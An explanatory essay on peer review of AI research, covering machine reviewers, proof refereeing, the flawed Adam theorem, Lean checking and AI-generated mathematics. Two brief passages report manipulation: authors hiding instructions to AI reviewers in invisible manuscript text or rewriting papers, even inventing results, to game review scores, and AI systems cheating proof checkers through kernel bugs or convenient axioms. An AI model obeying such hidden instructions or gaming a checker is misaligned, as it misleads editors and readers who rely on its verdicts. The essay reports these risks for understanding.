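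For *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from 20 journals in medicine, biology and general science. The four models tested found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Three-quarters of their reviews of the original articles recommended major revision or rejection, although those articles had already passed review. The rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. Hamroun takes this as a sign of poor judgment. Some of the criticism may have been fair, since published papers often contain mistakes, but a model that recommends revision every time doesn't help an editor choose between articles.

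The review system that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used for its 2026 conference did better. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, had a language model insert 783 faults into accepted papers from the previous year. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for a review. Its detection rate was highest for faults in technical correctness (76%) and lowest for faults in how a paper presents its significance (45%).

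| Study | Reviewer | Papers | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | Human reviewers | Medical papers, nine major errors each | 29% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 error checker | Five AI papers, 90 errors in all | 60% |
| Biswas and colleagues | One prompt | AI papers, 783 faults | 43% |
| Biswas and colleagues | Full AAAI-26 system | The same papers | 64% |
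| Hamroun | Four language models | Journal articles, one flaw each | 17% to 61% |

The rows can't be compared directly, because they cover different fields and the errors differed in difficulty. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. An inserted error may clash with the text around it, while an author's own mistake has usually gone unnoticed through several readings by people who wanted the paper to be right. Still, a paper with a serious error can pass either human or machine review.

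### Writing for the machine

Authors can ask a language model to review their paper, revise it and ask again until the score improves. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, call this "paper laundering". They found that rewriting a paper with one prompt could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. Hatzel and colleagues point out that this prompt did not limit the rewrite to cosmetic changes, so some of the papers may really have improved.

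Hatzel and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on their 984 papers. Over ten rounds, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and edited it in response. One setting allowed only cosmetic edits, while another allowed anything that might get the paper accepted, including inventing results. Under some conditions, the overall score rose for 36% of the papers. Because the same model edited and reviewed the papers, the task was easier than it would be for an author who doesn't know which model a conference uses. Some scores would also have risen by chance on a second reading.

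Rewriting can raise a paper's score without being manipulative, because the score partly measures presentation. Zhao and colleagues' system revises a paper's text to raise a score designed to predict citations, with instructions to leave the experimental results alone. Human experts preferred the revised version 79% of the time. Clearer writing helps readers, but the evidence behind the claims stays the same.

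Other methods are plainly dishonest, such as hiding instructions to the model in manuscript text that human readers cannot see. Guo cites Vasu and colleagues' finding that confident phrasing also raises machine scores. Ananya made the general point in a 2026 *Science News* article headlined *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

Hiding a paper's weaknesses may not improve its rating, however. Guo deleted statements of limitations and negative results from 21 papers, and compared the effect with deleting the same amount of background text. The papers' estimated percentiles fell slightly, by 1.1 points for two OpenAI models and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both changes could be due to chance, but they give authors no reason to leave out limitations.

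Confident writing can sway human reviewers too, but an author may be able to test a paper on a public model hundreds of times before submitting, which is not possible with the actual human reviewers.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

In late 2025, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI review had no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised its own draft before writing the final version. Producing all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with a donation.

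Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine questions. The largest lead, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. On the other three questions, respondents thought the AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues, by 0.38 points, and were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors and unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

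Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the review had changed their view of the paper. Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

These are opinions from volunteers who knew which reviews came from a machine. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the overall comparison partly reflects who gave the ratings. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because committee members also tended to prefer the AI reviews, though less strongly than authors did. The pilot provides no evidence on whether AAAI's decisions became more accurate, because every paper received an AI review, leaving no comparison group.

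### Machine review as a first check

The case for machine review is strongest when the machine only points out possible errors. A person can check the passage and decide whether the objection is right, which is usually much quicker than finding the error. A wrong score is harder to spot because there is no passage to check.

The evidence on precision supports this use. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 83% of the mistakes their program flagged. Guo had a second model check the weaknesses raised by two versions of Claude Opus. It classified 83% and 87% of them as supported by the paper's text and 5% and 8% as contradicted by it, though a human check would have been more convincing. Bianchi and colleagues' program also proposed corrections for 207 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of these were right, so authors could use such a program before they submit.

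A clean result from a machine checker is weaker evidence about a paper than a confirmed error. Suppose 30% of papers contain a serious mistake, and a checker flags 60% of those papers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A flag raises the chance that a paper contains a serious mistake from 30% to 72%, while a clean result lowers it only to 16%, which is not enough to treat the paper as correct.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They report that the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. They also describe two smaller comparisons with opposite results. At *BMJ Open*, human reports on 119 articles contained more varied and detailed points than ChatGPT's. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did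 not know which reviews were AI-written rated those by three models higher on five of seven criteria. A good written report can still reach the wrong verdict, and the results on scores give little reason to let a machine decide.

Guo recommends that conferences use models to raise possible problems and rank papers, and leave people to weigh the problems. In one of his tests, four models reviewed a paper that had won an outstanding paper award at ICML 2026. All four noticed the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, but two rated the paper a 4, one a 3 and one a 2.

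## How referees treat papers made mostly of theorems

Checking a proof is slow, specialised work, and many referees check only parts of it, even though the whole argument is on the page and, unlike with an experiment, nobody has to collect data again.

### What a theorem asks of a reviewer

The main results of a theory paper are theorems, supported by proofs. Many other AI papers add a theorem or two to support an experimental result. In *Adam*, for example, Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced what is now the most popular method for training neural networks. They tested it on several tasks and offered a proof that it works under certain conditions. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2015 conference.

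A reviewer of a theorem must first ask whether its definitions fit the problem. Kingma and Ba measured success by regret, a method's total loss (error) over a series of steps minus that of the best single setting chosen with hindsight. Someone who trains a neural network cares mainly about a different quantity, how well the finished model handles new data.

The reviewer then has to ask whether the assumptions hold in practice. Kingma and Ba's theorem covers only convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl. The paper acknowledges that the losses of neural networks are not convex. The theorem also requires one of Adam's settings to fall towards zero during training, but the recommended default keeps it at 0.9.

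The reviewer reaches the proof only after this, and still has to judge whether the result matters. A theorem may be correct but describe a situation that never arises, and a paper may contain an excellent method even if its theorem is false.

An expert can judge the definitions, the assumptions and the importance of the result from the main text. Checking the proof usually means working through an appendix, which NeurIPS reviewers are not required to read.

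### Journals and conferences compared

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), the sociologist Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and 8 people who worked for publishers. He reports that these journals usually ask only one referee to check a paper's proofs. Editors told him that a second full check would waste scarce effort. The interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, and some had spent 50 hours or more on a single one. Reported times in other disciplines range from two to six hours.

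Top mathematics journals also judge a result's importance and its correctness separately, while an AI conference judges them together. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, Greiffenhagen's article on the same interviews, describes how editors first ask senior experts for a quick opinion on whether a result is important. They look for someone to check the proofs only if that opinion is favourable. The checking often goes to a younger mathematician with more time and patience.

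Some conferences in theoretical computer science fall between these two models. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) describe them in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, drawing on Löwe's experience on the conferences' committees.

| | Mathematics journal | Theoretical computer science conference | General AI conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referees per paper | Usually one | Three or four | Usually three or four |
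| Time for a report | About 14 weeks | Three to four weeks | About four weeks |
| Checking the proofs | The main task of the technical referee | Preferred, but a referee may admit to not having done it | Optional where the proofs are in an appendix |
| Later journal version | Not applicable | Common | Rare |

Reviewers at AI conferences also have several papers to read in the same few weeks. ICLR (2025) reported an average of 2.6 papers per reviewer. If all of these were theory papers and a reviewer spent as long on each as a mathematical referee would, the work would take 21 to 26 hours.

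An AI paper has more reviewers, which might make up for the shorter time, but only if some of them read the proofs. If each of three reviewers independently has a 20% chance of checking a proof properly, there is a 51% chance that none of them does. Each reviewer may also assume that another will check it, which a journal's only referee cannot do.

### What mathematical referees do

In 2009, Geist and colleagues sent five questions to 27 editors of mathematics journals, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about checking proofs, six thought a referee should check all of them in detail, and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six added that, in practice, that editor was happy to find a referee who checked some. Estimates of how long the checking should take ranged from 5 to 80 hours.

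The editors estimated, on average, that 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The average estimate was 61% among editors of top journals and 43% among editors of middling ones. If each paper had one referee, about half of published papers would have received a good check. These figures are guesses by a few editors, and those who replied may differ from those who did not.

Greiffenhagen's interviews, together with 100 referees' reports he collected, show that referees seldom read a proof line by line. They first look for the outline of the argument and identify the steps where the difficulty must lie, which they often know from having tried the problem themselves. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, where "the action has to be". Referees then study these steps closely and pass over the ones that look routine. Another interviewee read the first part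 of a 34-page paper carefully and believed the second part "because it was very plausible".

Referees also slow down when something looks suspicious, such as a result stronger than the methods should allow or a sudden change in the level of detail. Greiffenhagen cites similar findings by Andersen, who interviewed seven mathematicians for work on acceptable gaps in proofs. Andersen's referees compared a result with what they already knew, and typically checked it in detail only if it surprised them. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it is least likely to catch a mistake in a familiar-looking step that leads to an expected result.

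Every published proof has gaps, because a proof that spelled out each step would be too long to follow. The philosopher Don Fallis, whom Geist and colleagues cite, distinguishes steps that the author checked and left out for brevity from steps that the author never checked. Both kinds of gap look the same on the page, for example as "it is easy to see that". Referees find such gaps far more often than outright mistakes. They ask for more detail, and the author can usually supply it.

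Sometimes an author cannot justify a step that the referee questions. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's last theorem, the referee Nick Katz emailed him questions, and Wiles answered nearly all of them easily. One revealed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. In other cases the referee can neither follow a step nor show that it is wrong, and the disagreement stays unresolved.

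An author's reputation affects how closely referees check proofs. Most mathematics journals tell referees who wrote the paper, and many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that a known author's proofs get less scrutiny than a newcomer's. Referees limit this trust to subjects where the author has a record, and some authors are known for being careless. Double-blind review at the large AI conferences removes known authors' advantage, but reviewers also lose information about which proofs need the closest reading.

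Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed that the author is responsible for a proof's correctness, and one said publication "is not a certificate for correctness". They still trusted published papers more than preprints, because at least one competent person had probably read them. Most of the journals they discussed were highly ranked, so refereeing at a typical journal may be less thorough. Several editors thought low-ranked journals hardly checked proofs.

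After publication, mistakes usually surface when someone, often the author, tries to use the result, so a paper nobody uses can stay wrong indefinitely. According to the abstract of *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it, because people with different backgrounds check it in different ways. A reader who cannot follow a theorem can likewise check whether other specialists have built on its proof.

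### A false theorem at ICLR

The theorem in the Adam paper shows how an error can get past reviewers and then past a very large readership. To train a model, a program repeatedly measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes, and moves the parameter downhill. For each parameter x, Adam keeps a running average m of recent slopes and a running average v of their squares. Leaving aside two small corrections, it uses each new slope g as follows:

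m becomes β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,

v becomes β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

x becomes x − αm/√v.

Here α is the step size, which must shrink over time for the theorem to hold, and β₁ and β₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how long old slopes count. Dividing by √v keeps the steps at a similar size whether the slopes are steep or shallow. Kingma and Ba claimed that after T steps on convex losses, Adam's average regret is at most proportional to 1/√T, so it approaches zero as T grows.

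At ICLR 2018, Reddi, Kale and Kumar of Google showed that this is false. Their paper, *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (revised in 2019), won one of the conference's best-paper awards. Their simplest counterexample has one parameter, x, restricted to values between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx on every third step and −x on the other two, where C is greater than 2. The losses over three steps sum to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1.

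Reddi and colleagues set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which the theorem allows. If C is 3, β₂ is 0.1, and Adam repeats a cycle once the running average has settled.

| Step | Slope | Running average of squared slopes (v) | Move, as a multiple of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 8.21 | 1.05 towards −1 |
| Second | −1 | 1.72 | 0.76 towards +1 |
| Third | −1 | 1.07 | 0.97 towards +1 |

The steep slope should outweigh the two shallow ones, but it also makes v large at the same step, which shrinks Adam's update. By the time the shallow slopes arrive, the steep slope's contribution to v has mostly decayed, so Adam takes nearly full steps. The parameter therefore moves 0.68α in the wrong direction every cycle and ends up at +1, the worst point available. The regret is then at least 2C − 4 every three steps, or 2 when C is 3, and the average regret never falls to zero. Ordinary gradient descent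 does not divide by √v, so it would move 3α toward −1 and 2α back each cycle, eventually reaching −1.

The mistake in the proof is the assumption that √v/α never decreases. The proof adds up the step-to-step changes in this quantity, each multiplied by the squared distance between the parameter and its best value. If no change is negative, replacing every distance with the largest possible one can only increase the sum, and the changes then cancel, leaving a single term. But in the example, v drops from 8.21 to 1.72 after the first step, so the change in √v/α is negative. Using the largest distance makes that term smaller, and the result is no longer an upper bound on the regret.

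A β₂ of 0.1 is far from the recommended 0.999, so Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ below √β₂, which includes the usual ones, Adam fails on some sequence of losses. At the usual settings, the steep slope has to be rarer and steeper. In a test with β₁ at 0.9 and β₂ at 0.99, they used a slope of 1,010 on every 101st step and −10 on the rest, and Adam again went to +1.

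In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) removed the remaining condition. They proved that, for every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂, Adam fails on the three-step example if C is only slightly above 2, and they extended the result to related methods including AdamW and Muon. But the harm can be tiny. By their formulas, C can exceed 2 by only about 0.00005 at Adam's default settings, which gives an average regret below 0.00004 per step.

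### The repair also contained an error

Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant called AMSGrad, which uses the largest v so far instead of the current one, so that Adam's problem cannot arise. They gave a proof that its average regret vanishes. On 7 April 2019, Tran and Le pointed out in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* that this proof was also invalid.

The new error was similar. Reddi and colleagues had replaced a changing β₁ with its maximum throughout a sum, which would be valid if every term were positive. Tran and Le worked through AMSGrad's first steps on the 1,010 example and showed that one term was positive and the next negative. They found the same error in the original Adam paper and in three papers by other researchers.

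Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof twelve days later. The conclusion still held, but the regret bound needed an extra constant factor. An expert referee might well have called this a gap that the authors could fill. But the paper, which was about an invalid proof, contained one too. The referees had accepted it, the conference had honoured it, and readers took about a year to report the error.

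Such errors still turn up. Heilman and Mohanty describe problems in a recent proof by others that Adam can diverge. The proof's example uses functions that are discontinuous except in one case, and the argument seems to cover only some of the settings stated in the theorem. Heilman and Mohanty consider the problems fixable.

### Why reviewers missed the error and Adam stayed useful

Reviewers probably missed the error in 2015 because the theorem was a small part of the Adam paper. Kingma and Ba put the proof in an appendix and relied mainly on experiments in which the method trained models quickly. A reviewer could reasonably recommend acceptance for the method alone.

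The result would also have looked plausible to an expert. The claimed limit on regret was comparable to the best known ones, and the assumption behind it holds for ordinary gradient descent and for AdaGrad, an earlier method that Adam builds on. Referees who work as Greiffenhagen's interviewees do would have had little reason to check that step closely. According to Reddi and colleagues, people had noticed that such methods sometimes failed to converge in practice, but a bad training run has many possible causes, so it would not have led them directly to the faulty line in the appendix.

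The error did little harm to Adam's users because they had never depended on the theorem, which even as stated did not apply to neural networks. The counterexamples are also built in an order that makes failure easier to produce. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) points out that Reddi and colleagues fix the settings first and then choose losses on which those settings fail. People who train models start with the losses and can adjust the settings until training works. Heilman and Mohanty report that, in this order, one can choose settings for which Adam converges.

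Others have since proved weaker guarantees that are closer to real use. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020) shows that, for non-convex losses and with suitable settings, Adam approaches a point where the loss is flat, though not necessarily the best point.

The developers of BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 trained these language models with Adam or AdamW. The original Adam paper has nearly 250,000 citations, and Adam still appears to be used far more than AMSGrad, although AMSGrad has better guarantees. ICLR gave the paper its main award for lasting influence (*Announcing the Test of Time Award Winners from ICLR 2015*, ICLR, 2025).

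The 2015 reviewers were therefore right that the paper was important, but they missed the error in its theorem. Their acceptance was a good sign that the method was worth trying. However, anyone who built another proof on the theorem would have inherited the error, and several researchers did inherit the part that Tran and Le found.

### Mathematics for show

Reviewers can also give credit to mathematics that adds nothing. The mathematician Kimmo Eriksson tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012), with an online experiment on 200 people who had postgraduate degrees and experience reading research. Each participant judged the quality of the research in two published abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson had chosen one of the two at random and added a sentence from an unrelated paper, containing an equation that made no sense in its new context.

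Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher. The effect did not appear among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who review AI papers, most of whom have technical training. It is more relevant to journalists, officials and other readers without that training. Participants also saw only abstracts, with no proof to check or colleague to ask.

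In machine learning, the best-known criticism is *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), an essay by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt. They borrow the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for mathematics that impresses or confuses readers instead of making an argument clearer. One form is a theorem that lends authority to an experimental paper without supporting its main claim. Another is a passage that moves between formal and informal statements, so readers cannot tell what the authors have proved.

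Lipton and Steinhardt give the Adam theorem as an example of the first form, since a paper about training neural networks perhaps did not need a result about convex losses. Steinhardt also criticises a theoretical discussion in one of his own papers for having little to do with the algorithm it accompanied. Lipton recalls that an experienced colleague told him early in his doctorate that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave and did not approve of it.

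The essay relies on examples its authors chose, so it cannot show how common the problem is or how much it affects decisions. But if reviewers reward a theorem for the technical depth it seems to add, and seldom read its proof, authors have an incentive to include one even if it is irrelevant or false.

Theorems about simplified situations can also be useful. A proof for convex losses can reveal why a method works or when it should fail, and the counterexample to Adam led to new methods even though its losses are artificial. The value of such theorems depends on whether the authors explain how the simplified case relates to the one they care about. A reader can test this by imagining the paper without the theorem. If the main claim would be just as well supported, the theorem should not raise the reader's confidence in it.

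### Theory venues and general conferences

Theorists can instead submit to specialised conferences. The main ones are the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), which covers the mathematics of machine learning, and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), which covers theoretical computer science more broadly. Most of their reviewers are theorists, so they are more likely to know which step of an argument should be hard and less likely to mistake a standard result for a deep one.

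Geist and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that referees agree more about papers made mostly of theorems. They obtained anonymous scores from seven conferences in theoretical computer science and one in mathematics, and measured agreement between pairs of referees using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 at the mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 at the others. It averaged 0.13 for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences. For comparison, the decisions of the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 give a kappa of about 0.34, even though each committee combined several reviewers.

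Greater variation in the quality of the submissions, or discussion that brought the referees' scores closer together, may have raised kappa. The comparison with NeurIPS is also rough because the scales differed. Löwe later argued that agreement between referees cannot show whether mathematical knowledge is more secure than other knowledge.

Theory conferences also share some weaknesses with general ones. Referees have only three or four weeks, committee members often pass papers on to others, and a referee may admit to not having checked the details or followed the proofs. Traditionally this mattered less, because authors would later send a full version to a journal for slower refereeing, but most machine learning papers never get that second check.

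Even prominent results can contain errors at this stage. At STOC in 2016, László Babai presented a much faster algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. In January 2017, Harald Helfgott found a mistake in the analysis of the algorithm's speed while preparing a lecture on the proof. Babai withdrew the claim and repaired the argument within days. The result had attracted so much attention that someone was bound to study it line by line, but few theorems in conference appendices are read that closely.

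Acceptance at COLT or STOC is probably better evidence that a theorem is correct than acceptance at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, but nobody can yet say how much better. Finding out would require auditing proofs from both kinds of conference. The specialised conferences may be a weaker guide to whether a theorem matters for real AI systems, because their reviewers can value a result for its technique or its place in a line of theory.

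ICLR's acceptance rates for gradient descent and bandits do not support some theorists' suspicion that general conferences undervalue their work. Xu and colleagues report that both topics were above the overall rate in 2025 and again in 2026, when their rates were 36.4% and 34.3%, compared with 32.2% overall. Both topics were growing slowly, and the ten slow-growing topics that Xu and colleagues list had an average acceptance rate of only 24.6% in 2026. However, authors may send ICLR only the theory papers that they expect its reviewers to like.

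Where some kinds of paper are at a disadvantage, matching reviewers to the kind of contribution may help. Xu and colleagues cite the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose organisers deliberately did this. An earlier disadvantage for unusual kinds of paper did not persist. But reviewers of papers labelled "Theory" at NeurIPS get no extra time to read the proofs.

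## Proofs checked by machine and what remains for referees

Referees skip steps in a proof because they don't have time to check them all. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Writing a proof this way used to take experts years, but AI systems can now do much of the work.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is the best-known proof checker. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's language, where every symbol has an exact meaning. This example defines even numbers and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

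```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if n = k + k for some natural number k. The theorem states that if m and n are both even, then so is m + n. Its proof takes numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b, then uses a + b as the k for m + n. The command "omega" does the arithmetic.

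Commands like omega are complicated programs and may have bugs, but this does little harm because each command has to produce a full proof in a much simpler internal language. A small program, the kernel, checks that proof against a fixed list of logical rules and rejects it if any step does not follow. Readers have to trust the kernel and a few standard axioms, but not the author or the AI system that wrote the proof.

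A formal version of the Adam proof would have failed at the faulty line, because Kingma and Ba would have had to prove that √v/α never decreases.

The kernel can also have bugs. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a past soundness bug, the kind that can let a checker accept a false theorem. It also discusses the worry that AI systems will cheat to get a proof accepted, for example by exploiting such a bug or adding a convenient axiom. The post concludes that Lean code is important evidence, but AI-written code needs some tests first. Researchers can check the proof with a second, independently written kernel and list the axioms the proof uses.

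### A correct theorem about the wrong thing

If n and k in the example can be fractions, then 3 is even, because 3 = 1.5 + 1.5, and so is every other number. The theorem about sums is still true and a proof of it still passes the kernel, but the familiar word "even" now has an unexpected meaning.

In research the difference can be harder to see. Kingma and Ba's limit on Adam's average regret after T steps is K/√T, with the same constant K for every T. Suppose a formal version required only that for every T there is some K. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", but the weaker one is true even when Adam fails, because K can grow with T. In the three-step counterexample, Adam's average regret stays near 2/3, so K = 2 is enough for 9 steps and K = 20 for 900.

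A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict one another. The kernel will accept it, but it applies to nothing.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the claim in the paper, which is much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, points out that a reader of the release has twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages.

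Such a mismatch came up in 2026, when OpenAI gave a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use Yang–Mills theories to describe forces between elementary particles. On 3 November the committee reported that it was checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's statement of 25 November, reported that the formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Lean's kernel could not have detected either problem.

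### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the usual greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. In 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they could not check all the computer calculations. The journal published a shortened version in 2005.

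Hales started a project in 2003 to write the whole proof in a form that proof checkers could verify. The team finished on 10 August 2014, and a journal published its account in 2017. During the project, Hales and colleagues listed errors in the original proof, but the theorem stood. The referees' confidence was justified in this case, though removing the remaining doubt took eleven years of further work.

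AI has made formalising proofs much faster. On 20 May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a post on skybrian-links, a mathematician recalled that formalising part of the number theory involved had "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formal proof that assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

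### Results announced before any review

Readers can check some results without Lean or a referee. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and announced it in a tweet. The conjecture is that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere. In Alpöge's example, the determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse.

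Alpöge linked to an online calculator that confirms these facts. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) recounts that within about a day, other people had validated the example and leading mathematicians had written about it. A journal could have added nothing to the evidence that the example is correct.

In September OpenAI announced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, though mathematicians dispute the credit for it. On 21 September, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. The company then had to decide how to release the solutions.

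### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers on GitHub. OpenAI grouped the papers into 372 results and had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

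One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of its theorem has nine lines and uses the standard library's existing definition of the function, so a reader of Lean can check quite easily that it matches the announced result. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that if a human had produced one of the release's proofs, "it would be an instant Fields Medal".

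Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three other proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The Xena blog attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error in papers that had no Lean code. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run the blog's recommended tests on the Lean code in the release.

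OpenAI had asked a group of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), for advice. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group drew on more than 600 survey replies and asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It said that companies that did so anyway should release significant results as soon as possible, even if no human yet understood them. For each result, it wanted them to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, and to formalise the proof where possible.

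OpenAI followed this advice only in part. It released the papers without waiting for people to understand them, but Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. The count of about 4,000 problems tried helps readers judge the model, since it shows that most attempts failed, but it doesn't affect whether a checked proof is correct.

### The dispute over its effect

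Hugo Duminil-Copin, a French mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2022, strongly objected to such releases. According to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026), he warned that they could disrupt research, undermine careers and discourage young scholars.

In *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics rejected the claim that the release advances mathematics, called the release "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association also complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, answered by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted all his new identities. He agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies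 to behave better, and argued that people who understood the new ideas could find further uses for them.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London defended releasing the papers before humans had finished checking them. *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*, a report by 王 (2026) for *China Science Daily*, quotes him as saying that people waste resources if they keep working on a theorem that already has a proof. Alpöge acknowledged that the release might lead some mathematicians to abandon projects, but called it a momentous event in the history of mathematics.

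Buzzard's argument is strong if the work is meant only to establish whether a theorem is true. But a doctoral student also works on a problem to learn how to do research and to produce something an employer can judge. If a company releases a correct proof first, the student loses the result they would have shown employers, and perhaps some of the training. Duminil-Copin's objection would therefore still apply even if every paper in the release were checked and found correct.

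### What publication adds to a checked proof

Once a proof has passed a sound checker, a referee's verdict adds almost nothing to a reader's confidence in its steps. Suppose a reader is 99.9% sure the steps are correct, and referees are four times as likely to accept a correct proof as an incorrect one. Acceptance then raises the reader's confidence to 99.97%. For an unchecked proof, acceptance could raise it from 70% to 90%.

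Publication can still help with questions the checker leaves open. A referee can compare the formal statement with the title and abstract, look for earlier versions of the ideas, and judge whether the result deserves a specialist's time. An editor can insist on proper credit and a readable explanation. Gross's committee, which is not a journal, did several of these jobs in Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues argue that groups like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period so it can appear with an account of what it establishes. After criticism that they had withheld OpenAI's files, they released the rest on 25 November, with each item marked as unassessed.

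If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the usual route of a preprint, journal review and talks. Otherwise, it wants the company to help pay for the work of understanding the proof, with the mathematical community in charge. After OpenAI disproved the Erdős conjecture, mathematicians wrote a separate paper explaining the proof, and one of them improved the result in another paper, as he told Gizmodo in *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*. Those papers made an already correct result more useful.

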